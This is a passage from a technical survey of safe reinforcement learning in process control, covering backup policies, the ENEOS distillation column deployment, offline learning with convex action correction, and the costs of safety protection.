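An agent can also add a correction to the action of a conventional controller that keeps running. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) applies this method, called residual policy learning, to the Tennessee Eastman plant. The plant receives the sum of the two actions, so it runs as before when the agent's correction is zero.

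Abbas and colleagues first train the agent to imitate the controller, and train the critic on the combined action so that it doesn't begin with arbitrary estimates. However, the combined action is the sum of the agent's and the controller's actions. Taken literally, their formulas would double the controller's action if the agent copied it perfectly, so later learning would have to undo part of the imitation.

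A statistical model identifies abnormal conditions, and the agent acts only during these. This leaves normal production undisturbed, but the agent explores when the plant may be closest to its limits. The conventional controller serves as a backup in situations the agent hasn't learnt to handle. Abbas and colleagues report that this approach performed better than earlier learning methods, which had struggled to match conventional control on this plant.

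### What a prior leaves open

A safety prior makes bad actions less likely, but it doesn't forbid them. The agent that starts from +6 points of coolant still proposes an unsafe action 4% of the time, and without a filter the plant would carry it out. Learning can also move the policy away from its safe starting point if the critic is wrong. Fixed structures such as a recipe rule out many actions, but they don't check whether the rest are safe in the plant's current state.

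A prior can also keep the agent near a mediocre solution. In the method of Lin and colleagues, the agent is penalized for every departure from the older controller, so it has no incentive to take a better action if the benefit is smaller than the penalty. The YANN agent has no such penalty, but without exploration noise it may never try a profitable action far from the linear law. A recipe agent can't discover a feed pattern that the recipe has no instruction for. Loosening these restrictions lets the agent try more actions, including harmful ones.

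### Exploring with a conservative policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) addresses both problems with a method called SOOPER. The method starts with a conservative policy, which may come from a simulator or from historical data (the subject of the next section). This policy serves as a backup controller while a second policy explores.

SOOPER learns a model of the system that also estimates its own uncertainty. Safety means keeping the expected total cost of unsafe events in an episode within a budget *d*. Before executing the exploring policy's action *a*, SOOPER checks whether

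$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s,a)<d$$

The first term is the cost so far in the episode. *Q*_c is a cautious estimate of the future cost if the system executes *a* and the conservative policy chooses every later action. It includes a penalty wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. If the sum reaches the budget, the conservative policy acts instead. The following invented example has a budget of 2 and ignores discounting.

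| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted cost to come | Charge for uncertainty | Total | Policy that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 | Exploring |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | Conservative |
| The same, after more data | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | Exploring |

The unfamiliar action has the lower predicted cost, but SOOPER blocks it until the model has enough data nearby. The exploring policy gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states so that it collects this data. The policy trains on simulated episodes in the learnt model, where mistakes do no harm, and SOOPER applies the check when the policy acts on the real system.

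A simulated episode ends whenever the conservative policy would take over. The exploring policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the conservative policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 40 points and a safe alternative would earn 60, the exploring policy learns to take the alternative. Training therefore encourages it to improve on the conservative policy rather than imitate it where it performs poorly.

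Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every episode stays within the budget in expectation. They also prove that the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from a factor for how hard the system is to learn. Ignoring that factor, four times as many episodes would halve the average loss per episode. The proofs rest on several assumptions:

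- **The system:** its random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and its response to actions is smooth, with known bounds on how fast it can change.
- **The model:** its uncertainty estimates must cover the true behavior of the system.
- **The conservative policy:** it must be safe under every model that fits the initial knowledge, and the assumption about its cost covers all states, including those it would never visit by itself.

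In the experiments, the uncertainty estimate is the disagreement among several neural networks, and this estimate may not meet the second assumption. SOOPER still stayed within its budget on all five simulated tasks where the test conditions differed from the prior's training conditions. The competing algorithms started from the same priors, but some did not remain safe, which supports the view that a prior alone is not enough.

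Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior came from a physics simulator, and the car made 60 decisions a second with delays in its steering and measurements. In five training runs, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and the final reward was about twice the prior's.

None of these systems was a chemical plant. The guarantee is also only statistical, and Wendl and colleagues leave limits on individual states to future work. They do the same for systems that run without resets, so the guarantee does not extend to continuous plants, though it could still apply to batch reactors. The assumption about the conservative policy may be the hardest to meet. Engineers usually tune a PID controller around one operating point, and working well there does not show that it could return a reactor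 to safety from a temperature and composition that only an exploring agent would reach.

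## A distillation column and a polymerisation reactor: keeping trial and error out of the plant

A policy learnt from a simulator or from past records can give an agent a safe starting point for exploration, or it can run a plant without exploring further. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has controlled a working distillation column since 2022 with a policy trained by trial and error on a simulator. Researchers at Imperial College London and Shell have trained a policy for a simulated polymerisation reactor entirely on recorded data, with no trial and error. Neither agent explored freely on a live chemical plant.

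### The column and its conflicting goals

The column stands in the company's Yokkaichi plant and purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Heat turns part of the mixture into vapour, which rises through the liquid flowing down and becomes richer in whatever boils most easily. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, and a fluctuating liquid level can spoil the product. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant therefore has to control both the heat supply and the level in the column tightly.

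A Yokogawa vice president describes the column's two heat sources in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Waste heat from other processes saves energy, but its supply varies. Steam from a boiler can make up the difference, at a cost. Saving energy therefore conflicts with keeping the column's level steady, because the more the column relies on waste heat, the more changes in its supply disturb the level. Rain and snow also disturb the level.

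The plant already used PID control and MPC, but neither had managed to automate this task. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, day and night.

### An algorithm that needs few trials

Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, developed its learning algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), which tested a related algorithm on a plant simulator, explains that the factorial part breaks up the set of possible actions. If each valve has 20 possible settings, two valves have 400 combinations and four have 160,000. An algorithm that can consider the valves separately has only 40 settings to evaluate for two valves, or 80 for four.

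According to Chemical Processing, FKDPP needed about 30 learning trials on the simulator. Needing so few trials saves computing and engineering time, but it doesn't make the plant safer, because a bad trial on a simulator does no harm.

### Handing over the valves

ENEOS Materials, which was then part of JSR Corporation, began the project with Yokogawa in August 2020. Yokogawa (2022) described the safety steps after the first test. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave a fuller account at a Yokogawa conference in 2026, which Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports. The handover had four stages:

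1. The companies built a dynamic simulator from design information and plant data, and the agent learnt on it by trial and error.
2. Engineers checked the policy against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and then against live data. If they couldn't explain its behavior or see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the agent's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
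4. The agent set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the agent and return to normal control.

Past data can show which settings the agent would have chosen, but not how the column would have responded to them, because the column was running on the operators' settings. The six months of approvals provided that information. They also worked as a safety correction, with a person doing the blocking. This was practical because the operators had about 15 minutes between adjustments. The stirred-tank reactor of Bo and colleagues needs a decision every six seconds, which is too often for a person to review each one.

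A Japanese government body, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, included the planned system in its *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). The summary lists a year of data from the actual equipment for testing, and a requirement that the agent's output stay within the equipment's safe operating specifications. If this limit is a fixed range, it doesn't depend on the column's current state, just as a recipe's approved settings don't. The plant didn't rely on this limit alone, and according to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

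### Thirty-five days, then four years

The agent took control on 17 January 2022 and kept it for 840 hours, until the plant shut down for planned maintenance on 21 February. The companies had required at least 30 days for the test to count as a success. Control Global reports that no operator had to take over and that the column made no off-specification product. Operators making one round of adjustments every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 rounds in that time.

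The operators were nervous at first. Plant staff told Yokogawa that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. An unfamiliar move may be an improvement people had missed or may exploit an error in the simulator, and an operator watching the valve can't easily tell which. In this case, the column stayed stable. Yokogawa reports a working range of 5% either side of the target level, which the staff hope to narrow to about 2%.

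Thirty-five days is a short test: if failures occur at random at a constant rate, 840 hours without one shows with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every 12 days. The later record is stronger. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after the agent had controlled the column for almost a year while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. By 2026, according to Sakura, it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. By the same calculation, four trouble-free years would put the failure rate below about one every 16 months, although this estimate relies on the company's own account and treats successive versions of the policy as one.

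### Who checked the savings

The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's adoption announcement (2023), the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column consumes. If a column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 2 of them to maintain the level, a 40% saving on those 2 tonnes would be 0.8 tonnes an hour, or 8% of the total. The announcement doesn't give the amount in tonnes or the period of manual operation used for comparison.

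The figure comes from the companies. Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa, interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), explained that the customer had calculated and approved it. This is better than a supplier's own estimate, since the customer pays for the steam, but ENEOS Materials was also a partner in the project and its publicity. None of the published accounts mentions an independent check of the savings:

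- The government summary dates from before the agent controlled the column.
- Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article.
- FKDPP won the Prime Minister's Prize at the Japan Industrial Technology Awards, which Yokogawa (2023) announced, and later an award from Chemical Processing that a panel of engineers judged. Neither award is an audit of the plant's steam data.

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials consulted the government's guidelines on AI reliability when they evaluated the policy. But in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi acknowledged that the industry also needs third-party guidelines on what suppliers may install.

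Yokogawa has since used the same approach at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several agents jointly control the removal of acid gases. These agents also trained on a simulator first, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in power.

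### Learning from recorded data

Many plants have no simulator good enough for this. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) point out that accurate dynamic simulators are expensive to build and maintain, and often too slow for training. They prefer offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from records of how people and existing controllers ran the process. These records already exist, and learning from them can't disturb the plant.

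The drawback is that the agent can't test its conclusions. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the immediate reward and the second term is the discounted value of the best action *a*′ in the next state *s*′. Suppose the records contain two coolant settings for that state, worth 10 and 12 points. A third setting, which nobody has ever used, would lead to a runaway, but the critic happens to rate it at 20. The formula picks the 20 and passes it back to earlier states. An exploring agent would eventually try the setting and discover the mistake, in a real reactor at the price of a runaway. An offline agent never finds out, so its policy may aim for a reward that doesn't exist.

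Durkin and colleagues tested two methods that avoid this. Behavior cloning simply imitates the recorded actions, good or bad, and ignores the reward. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) also uses only recorded actions, but it favours the better ones. It fits the value *V* of each state by minimising

$$w\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\qquad w=\begin{cases}0.9 & \text{if } Q(s,a)>V(s)\\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

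If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 points and half are worth 10, the average is 5, but this formula gives *V* = 9. This is close to the value of the best recorded action, and the critic never has to estimate the value of an unrecorded one. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(5(*Q* − *V*)), so an action worth 0.2 more than *V* counts 2.7 times as much as one worth exactly *V*.

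### The polymerisation reactor

The test plant is a simulated stirred tank of one cubic metre in which small molecules (monomer) join into polymer chains and release heat. Every half hour, the agent changes the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. It receives noisy measurements of the temperature and the concentrations of monomer and polymer, but can't observe how much initiator is left or how many chains are growing. The reaction runs away at about 365 K, only 10 to 15 K above the setpoints.

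| Scenario | Polymer concentration (kg/m³) | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | from 0 to 100 | held at 350 K |
| Grade change down | from 100 to 90 | from 350 to 355 K |
| Grade change up | from 90 to 100 | from 355 to 350 K |

A grade change switches production from one type of polymer to another. Product made during the switch may be waste, so a faster change saves money, but the reactor can overheat during the switch.

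To create the records, Durkin and colleagues ran the simulated reactor under PI controllers, which are PID controllers without the derivative term. They ran each scenario 100 times, for 100 hours each time, with controller gains drawn at random from a tenfold range. Cautious gains left the reactor short of its setpoint at the end of a run, while aggressive ones risked a runaway during startup and the downward grade change. The agent had to combine the best parts of these runs.

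### Correcting an action by going downhill

A policy trained this way may still choose poor actions, so the researchers added a correction that works while the policy is running. It starts from a cost, the sum of the two setpoint errors:

$$c=|e_{\text{polymer}}|+|e_{\text{temperature}}|$$

A neural network is trained on the same records to predict this cost for any state and action. For a given state, the predicted cost is convex in the action, or bowl-shaped, so a search that keeps reducing it can't get stuck above the lowest point. This shape comes from keeping certain weights non-negative and using only activation functions that are convex and never decrease. The prediction can still depend on the state in any way, which is important because the best coolant temperature differs between a hot reactor and a cool one.

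The correction then takes five steps at each decision:

1. The policy observes the state *s* and proposes an action *a*.
2. The network calculates the slope of the predicted cost at *a*, written ∇*ĉ*(*s*, *a*).
3. The program moves the action downhill, to *a*\* = *a* − η∇*ĉ*(*s*, *a*), where η sets the length of the move.
4. If the result is outside the range the equipment allows, the program can cut it back to that range.
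5. The reactor executes the corrected action, and the calculation starts again half an hour later.

Step 3 can instead use a Newton step, which also uses the curvature of the bowl to choose how far to move. In an invented example, the only action is to change the coolant temperature by *a* K, and the predicted cost is 4 + ½(*a* + 3)². The policy proposes a change of +1 K.

| Correction | Executed change | Predicted cost |
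|---|---|---|
| None | +1 K | 12 |
| Slope, η = 0.5 | −1 K | 6 |
| Slope, η = 2.5 | −9 K | 22 |
| Newton step | −3 K | 4 |

Convexity ensures that the correction starts in the right direction, but the correction can still be too large. With η = 2.5 it overshoots the minimum and makes the predicted cost higher than with no correction. Durkin and colleagues report that they had to tune η for this reason.

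The researchers call the correction a safety layer, but unlike the safety filters described earlier, it doesn't check actions against a limit. It changes every action that isn't already at the bottom of the bowl. Being 5 K too cold adds as much to the cost as being 5 K too hot, although only the hot reactor is closer to a runaway. An error of 1 K also counts the same as an error of 1 kg/m³. With setpoints of 350 K and 100 kg/m³, a reactor at 360 K with the right concentration has a cost of 10, while one at 350 K with 85 kg/m³ has a cost of 15. The correction would favour the first state, even though it is 5 K from a runaway. The researchers note that a cost could also include violations of pressure or temperature limits, but the one they tested doesn't.

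### Results against conventional control

The convex network predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary one, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47 on the grade change up. But using it for corrections reduced the actual cost more steadily. The two networks' corrections often changed the coolant temperature in opposite directions. Durkin and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network's predictions depended mainly on the state and little on the action, which made them accurate but a poor guide to improving the action. They ran this comparison in the scenario where the temperature has to fall, so it doesn't show how the corrections perform when a runaway is most likely.

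The next table gives average scores for all three scenarios, scaled so that the worst recorded PI run in each scenario scores 0 and the best scores 100.

| Scenario | PI controllers in the records | Behavior cloning | Behavior cloning, corrected | IQL | IQL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Grade change down | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
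| Grade change up | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Average | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

Behavior cloning almost failed on the upward grade change because it copied the sluggish controllers that dominated the records. The correction made it much faster, with some overshoot. IQL had little to correct, and its average rose by only 0.3 points. In the startup, its average fell slightly, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1, which matters more in a plant where even one bad startup is unacceptable.

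Durkin and colleagues conclude that offline learning can outperform traditional control, but they compare it with randomly tuned PI controllers, many of them poor, whereas an engineer would tune the controller first. The best PI run scored 100 in every scenario, higher than any learnt policy's average, though a single best run may partly reflect luck. They describe MPC as the prevailing method for such processes but don't test it. The results are good evidence that an agent can learn a good policy from mostly mediocre records, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-tuned conventional controller.

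The safety evidence is also thin. The researchers report that the reactor stayed within safe bounds when the correction guided the cloned policy through the upward grade change, but they give no count of violations for any controller. The scores measure how quickly and closely the reactor followed its setpoints.

### When the simulator is wrong

An agent trained on a simulator learns whatever earns the most reward there, even if it works only because of an error in the simulator. If the simulated column tolerates changes in waste heat better than the real one, the agent will rely too much on waste heat. Reviewing its recommendations on the plant can expose such an error, but only in conditions that occur during the review. For example, a six-month review has a 78% chance of missing a disturbance that happens on average once every two years.

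Gopalakrishnan maintains that FKDPP doesn't depend too heavily on the simulator's accuracy, but he gives no figures on how large an error it tolerates. PTQ (2025) describes a newer version of the method, in which software generates the simulator from two years of the plant's own data. This avoids building one by hand, but the simulator can be unreliable in any condition that didn't occur in those two years.

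### When the records are incomplete

Offline learning has the same gap. IQL avoids rating unrecorded actions during training, but once the policy is in control, a disturbance can take the plant to a state missing from the records, and the policy will still produce an action. The convex network can't be relied on to correct that action, because it learnt from the same records. Its bowl shape provides a downhill direction in every state, even where its prediction is wrong.

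The missing states are often the dangerous ones, because a well-run plant rarely comes close to a runaway. The simulated records had an advantage over records from a plant under steady control because random gains made the reactor behave in many different ways.

A system could at least detect when the plant is outside the range the system was trained for, so that an operator or a backup controller could take over. The government summary also covers a project by ENEOS Corporation and the software company Preferred Networks, whose program has to give such a warning. Durkin and colleagues leave estimates of uncertainty to future work.

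### When the plant changes

A policy that stops learning before it reaches the plant can't adapt when equipment wears out or is modified. The ENEOS Materials column went through maintenance shutdowns, but the published accounts differ on what happened to the policy. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa called the system robust because the same model could remain in use after modifications during a shutdown. In a later customer account, Yokogawa reported that a new, more stable version, which engineers had revised using data from the first run, began operation in April 2022 after the scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different modifications. Neither describes an agent that adapted by itself on the plant.

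The staff were also building another version, and planned to return to the existing one if the new one didn't work. This is sensible as long as the plant hasn't changed much since the existing version was made. After a larger change, such as a new heat exchanger, the old records no longer match the plant. Engineers then have to update the simulator, or let operators and conventional controllers run the plant until they have enough new records. Either way, they have to repeat the checks before handing over control again. Gopalakrishnan estimates that a first deployment typically takes one to two years. An agent could adapt faster by learning on the plant itself, but it would then need a shield, a safety filter or a backup controller while it explored.

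## What safety costs in profit, learning speed and remaining violations

When an agent learns on the plant, protecting it with a shield, a safety filter or a backup controller usually reduces output or slows learning, and some risk remains. The plant's owner has to weigh lost output, slower learning and remaining risk against each other, but few studies measure all three.

### Five measures

An owner would need five figures from a study:

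- **Violations during training**, counted from the agent's first action and including any runs that collected starting data.
- **Intervention rate**, or how often the safety correction acts.
- **Size of correction**, the average distance between the proposed and the executed action.
- **Profit with the correction active**, which is what the plant earns as long as the correction works.
- **Profit and violations without the correction**, which show how far the trained policy depends on it.

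The second and third can be written as

$$\text{rate}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[\lVert a_t-a_t^{*}\rVert\ge\delta\big]\qquad \text{size}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t-a_t^{*}\rVert$$

where *a* is the proposed action, *a*\* the executed action and *T* the number of steps. The symbol 𝟙 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, and the small threshold δ keeps rounding errors from counting as interventions. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses closely related quantities to train a filter. The filter loses reward in proportion to the squared change it makes, and earns a bonus when the change stays below a threshold.

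In the earlier coolant example, the agent that proposes +6 points on average needs a correction of about 0.8 points in 4% of steps. The agent that proposes −5 points needs a correction in nearly every step, of 7.5 points on average. The reactor stays within its limit in both cases, but the second agent depends far more on the filter.

Profit figures should be read alongside the number of violations. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested five safe-learning algorithms on simulated planning problems that an ordinary optimiser can solve exactly, so the best possible result within the rules is known. In one problem, the agent runs three compressors in an air separation unit for a month, deciding how hard to run each one, when to service it and how much gas to buy from outside.

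| Method | Operating cost | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 1,221.85 | 0 |
| TRPOLag | 1,272.61 | 19.85 |
| OnCRPO | 1,277.08 | 25.56 |
| CPO | 1,283.96 | 29.59 |
| P3O | 1,187.52 | 751.82 |
| DDPGLag | 1,700.98 | 11,675.99 |

P3O's cost was the lowest, at 2.8% below the exact optimum, which is possible only by violating constraints. In a separate supply-chain problem, the best algorithm violated no constraints but earned about a third less than the optimum. In a scheduling problem for a batch plant, all five algorithms lost money and violated constraints, although a profitable schedule without violations exists.

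### What the cases measured

The table collects the figures for the cases in the previous sections. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Case | Violations while learning | Corrections | Results with protection | Results without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | None in two experiments | – | Reward of 1.166, equal to the best possible | – |
| Water tank | – | – | Optimal policy, learnt sooner | Optimal policy, learnt later |
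| Stirred-tank reactor | None in 10,000 supervised episodes | – | Economic agents scored 2.2% and 3.4% more than a safety-only agent | 0.02% of episodes failed |
| Water treatment network | None | About 10% of proposals | – | Up to 12 violations per episode early on |
| Phycocyanin batches with backoffs | – | – | Product 0.166, violations in 1% of batches | Product 0.169, violations in 82% |
| Semi-batch reactor with backoffs | – | – | Product 532, violations in 9% of batches | Product 680, violations in 44% |
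| Vehicle heat pump | None | – | Within 2% of the best reward | – |
| Reactor with a YANN policy | None in 50 episodes | No correction used | – | Cost of 92, down from 94 |
| Polymerisation reactor with a recipe | – | No correction used | – | Over an hour faster per batch, no violations in 50 batches |
| Distillation column | Trained on a simulator | No operator takeover in 840 hours | 40% less steam | – |
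| Polymerisation reactor, offline IQL | Trained on records | Nearly every action | Score of 92.3 | Score of 92.0 |

Only the network study gives an intervention rate, and no row gives the average size of a correction. The two backoff studies come closest to measuring the trade-off between safety and output, because they report output and violations with and without protection. However, they report these only for finished policies.

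The rows also can't be ranked, because the studies count different things. In the stirred-tank study, a failure means leaving the invariant set, which can happen while the temperature is still within its limits. The backoff studies count batches with at least one violation, while Brandner and Lucia count individual states. Their best agent without a recipe had violations in 1.54% of states. That is about six per batch, so nearly every batch may have contained one, and the result is not necessarily safer than violations in 9% of batches.

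The amount of testing differs just as much. If trials are independent and have the same risk of failure, 10,000 episodes without a failure show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.03%. The heat pump's 18 simulated experiments would show only that it is below about 15%.

The last column mixes two kinds of test, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. In the stirred-tank study, the researchers switched off the supervisor after training, which measures how much the agent had learnt about safety. In the water tank and network studies, the researchers trained a separate agent without a shield, which measures what the shield prevented during learning.

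Finally, the studies use different safety standards. The tank's shield and the reactor's supervisor are meant to provide what Bloor and colleagues call hard safety, while the backoffs are meant to provide statistical safety. A method that permits violations in 10% of batches can run closer to a limit, so its higher output is not evidence that it is better.

### How protection costs money and how it saves it

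Protection lowers profit partly by keeping the plant further from a limit that may also be the most profitable place to operate, as the backoffs did in the semi-batch reactor.

Second, the agent never learns about regions that the protection blocks. Brorholt and colleagues found that their cautious shield can keep the agent on the first imperfect route it finds, even if a better and equally safe one exists. They also tried optimistic shields, which permit an action unless experience suggests it is unsafe. These help the agent find better routes, but in a reactor the agent might have to overheat a batch to learn that an action is unsafe.

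*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) requires that the agent never visit an unsafe state while learning, and acknowledges that this may limit the performance the agent can reach. Oh and colleagues showed that, in theory, a filter that permits every safe action does not reduce final performance. The loss in performance therefore comes from safe actions that a real filter blocks because its model is uncertain.

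Protection also saves money by preventing shutdowns, and this can outweigh slower learning. Suppose an unprotected agent trips the plant after every 12 hours of operation, and each restart takes 36 hours. The plant then runs only a quarter of the time, so a protected agent that never trips it could need four times as many operating hours to learn the same policy and still finish on the same day. The protected agent may not need more hours. Oh and colleagues note that earlier studies of filtered learning generally found it faster, because the agent wastes no time on failed runs.

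### The price of a 3 K margin

Suppose each extra kelvin raises a reactor's output by 0.8%, and a safety filter keeps the reactor 3 K below its temperature limit. The margin reduces output by 3 × 0.8% = 2.4%, or about nine days of production a year.

Whether the margin is worth its cost depends on what it prevents. Suppose the interlock trips the plant at the temperature limit, and each trip loses the plant a day and a half of production. Each day's highest temperature is normally distributed around the operating point, with a standard deviation of 1 K. As in the first section, the interlock fails once in every hundred times it has to act.

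| Margin | Days lost to the margin | Trips per year | Days lost to trips | Total days lost | Average time between interlock failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 K | 5.8 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 18.3 | 12 years |
| 3 K | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 200 years |
| 4 K | 11.7 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 11.7 | 8,700 years |

A margin of 3 K comes close to minimising lost production, but that calculation leaves out the injuries, deaths, toxic or flammable releases and reactor damage that can follow an interlock failure. Adding a fourth kelvin loses about two more days of production a year and makes an interlock failure roughly 40 times rarer. Workers and neighbours bear much of the harm, so an owner who minimises lost production will choose too small a margin. The intervals in the last column are probably too long, because a reactor that can run away has more large temperature excursions than a normal distribution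 predicts.

The same calculation can be used to value better predictions. If the daily peak varied by 2 K instead of 1 K, the margin with the smallest total loss would be about 5.4 K, and that loss would be about 18 days of production a year. Halving the uncertainty from 2 K to 1 K, with a better model or better instruments, would therefore save about eight days of production a year.

The nine days are also a loss only compared with a reactor running at its limit, which few plants attempt. Alhazmi's reference controller, for example, stayed well below the trip pressure. If operators currently keep the hypothetical reactor 5 K below its limit, an agent with a 3 K margin would raise output by 1.6%.

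### Learning the margin from the plant

The agent can also adjust the margin itself. Mayfrank, Velioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Koopman eNMPC*, simulated a stirred-tank reactor whose cooling runs on electricity. Power prices change every hour, and a store holds up to six hours of production, so the controller can cool less when power is expensive. An MPC with a learnt model chooses the actions. Reinforcement learning changes only the bounds that this MPC has to respect:

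$$x_{\min}+\theta_1\ \le\ x\ \le\ x_{\max}+\theta_2$$

Both adjustments θ start at zero. The agent tightens a bound if the MPC's model is often wrong near it, and may relax one if the MPC is too cautious. The result depends on how heavily the reward weighs violations against electricity costs. If a limit protects people, a designer could allow the agent only to tighten it.

Mayfrank and colleagues report that MPC trained with reinforcement learning controlled the process better than the same kind of MPC without it, and better than neural-network policies. Training took 2,500 hourly decisions, or 104 days of operation. The first 20 actions were random, and an episode stopped early only if a variable went outside its permitted range by more than that range's width. With a permitted temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 in the model's units, the reactor could reach 1.0 before the simulation stopped. A real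 reactor would need a separate safety correction during those 104 days.

A plant owner would want to see output and violations together from the first batch onwards. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports both for a simulated semi-batch polymer process, although it uses learning-based model predictive control rather than reinforcement learning. With a 95% chance constraint, batch 1 had no violations in any of 20 simulations. Without the constraint, large violations continued in later batches, even though the controller's data by then included actions that had broken the limits. The extra data alone did not prevent violations because the controller's calculation did not require a margin for uncertainty.

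*Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that the agent violated a constraint with a probability of about 0.094% during training. In evaluation afterwards, the learnt policy and a conventional MPC with a longer horizon both had violation probabilities between 0.08% and 0.10%. Learning was therefore about as safe as normal operation in this test, which did not involve a chemical plant.

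### Corrections and electricity costs in a steel plant

In *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch of Process Loads in Industrial Microgrids*, Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to schedule three production lines in a simulated steel plant, and measured both the corrections and the money. The plant is part of a microgrid, a local power network with its own wind and solar generation, and buys the rest of its electricity at changing prices. It has to finish 54 batches of steel a day. Each 80-ton batch passes through an arc furnace, a ladle furnace and a casting machine, and may wait no more than ten minutes between stages.

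Every five minutes, the agent decides which machines to run and at what power. The safety correction removes every combination of machines that would break the production rules, and moves its probability to permitted combinations, favouring those that need the fewest changes. The distance *d*(*a*, *b*) is the share of on/off decisions that differ between an excluded combination *a* and a permitted one *b*. The expected correction is then

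$$C=\sum_{a\ \text{excluded}}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{b\ \text{permitted}}\omega(b\mid a)\,d(a,b)$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives to *a*, and ω is the share of that probability that moves to *b*. During training, a penalty weight rises whenever the average of *C* exceeds a budget of 0.05. The agent therefore learns to propose actions that need little correction.

Paizulamu and colleagues also prove that the policy's probability of proposing an excluded action is at most *n* × *C*, where *n* is the number of on/off decisions and *C* is the budget. With nine machines and up to two batches per machine, *n* can reach 18, so a budget of 0.05 guarantees only that this probability is at most 90%. The budget limits the size of corrections much more tightly than their number, though both fell substantially in training.

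| Method | Daily electricity cost | Days that met the quota | Process-loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with correction | $29,422.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Repeated optimisation, three hours ahead | $39,721.20 | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | $57,946.30 | 100% | 0% |
| Agent trained without correction | – | 0% | 72.1% |

In this plant, the correction made profitable operation possible. Without it, the agent learned to start less work, which avoided penalties and saved electricity. Its reward rose during training even as it finished fewer and fewer batches, so the reward curve alone would have wrongly suggested successful learning.

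The agent saves about $10,300 a day compared with repeated optimisation. In the reward, a batch that waits too long between the two furnaces costs $14,000, so the saving would be more than cancelled if the correction failed to prevent one such delay a day.

The comparison has limits. Paizulamu and colleagues note that the optimiser's short horizon concentrates production in certain periods, so a longer horizon might reduce its costs. The optimiser takes 9.8 seconds per decision and has five minutes, which leaves time for a larger calculation. The test covered only 15 simulated days. The correction also stays active in operation, and the comparison agent never trained with it, so the results don't show how an agent trained with the correction would behave if the correction failed. The rules mainly prevent expensive production losses, such as a batch that waits too long, rather than dangerous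 events such as a runaway reaction.

### The price of refusing a doubtful policy

Protection can also cost money after training, when an owner refuses to use a policy that might have been safe. DEPLOY-RL, the test by Jang and colleagues for policies that have finished training, puts figures on these refusals. It predicts the probability *p̂* that a policy is unsafe and adds a margin *q*, calculated from its past underestimates:

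- If *p̂* + *q* is at most 5%, the test approves the policy.
- If *p̂* alone is above 5%, it rejects the policy.
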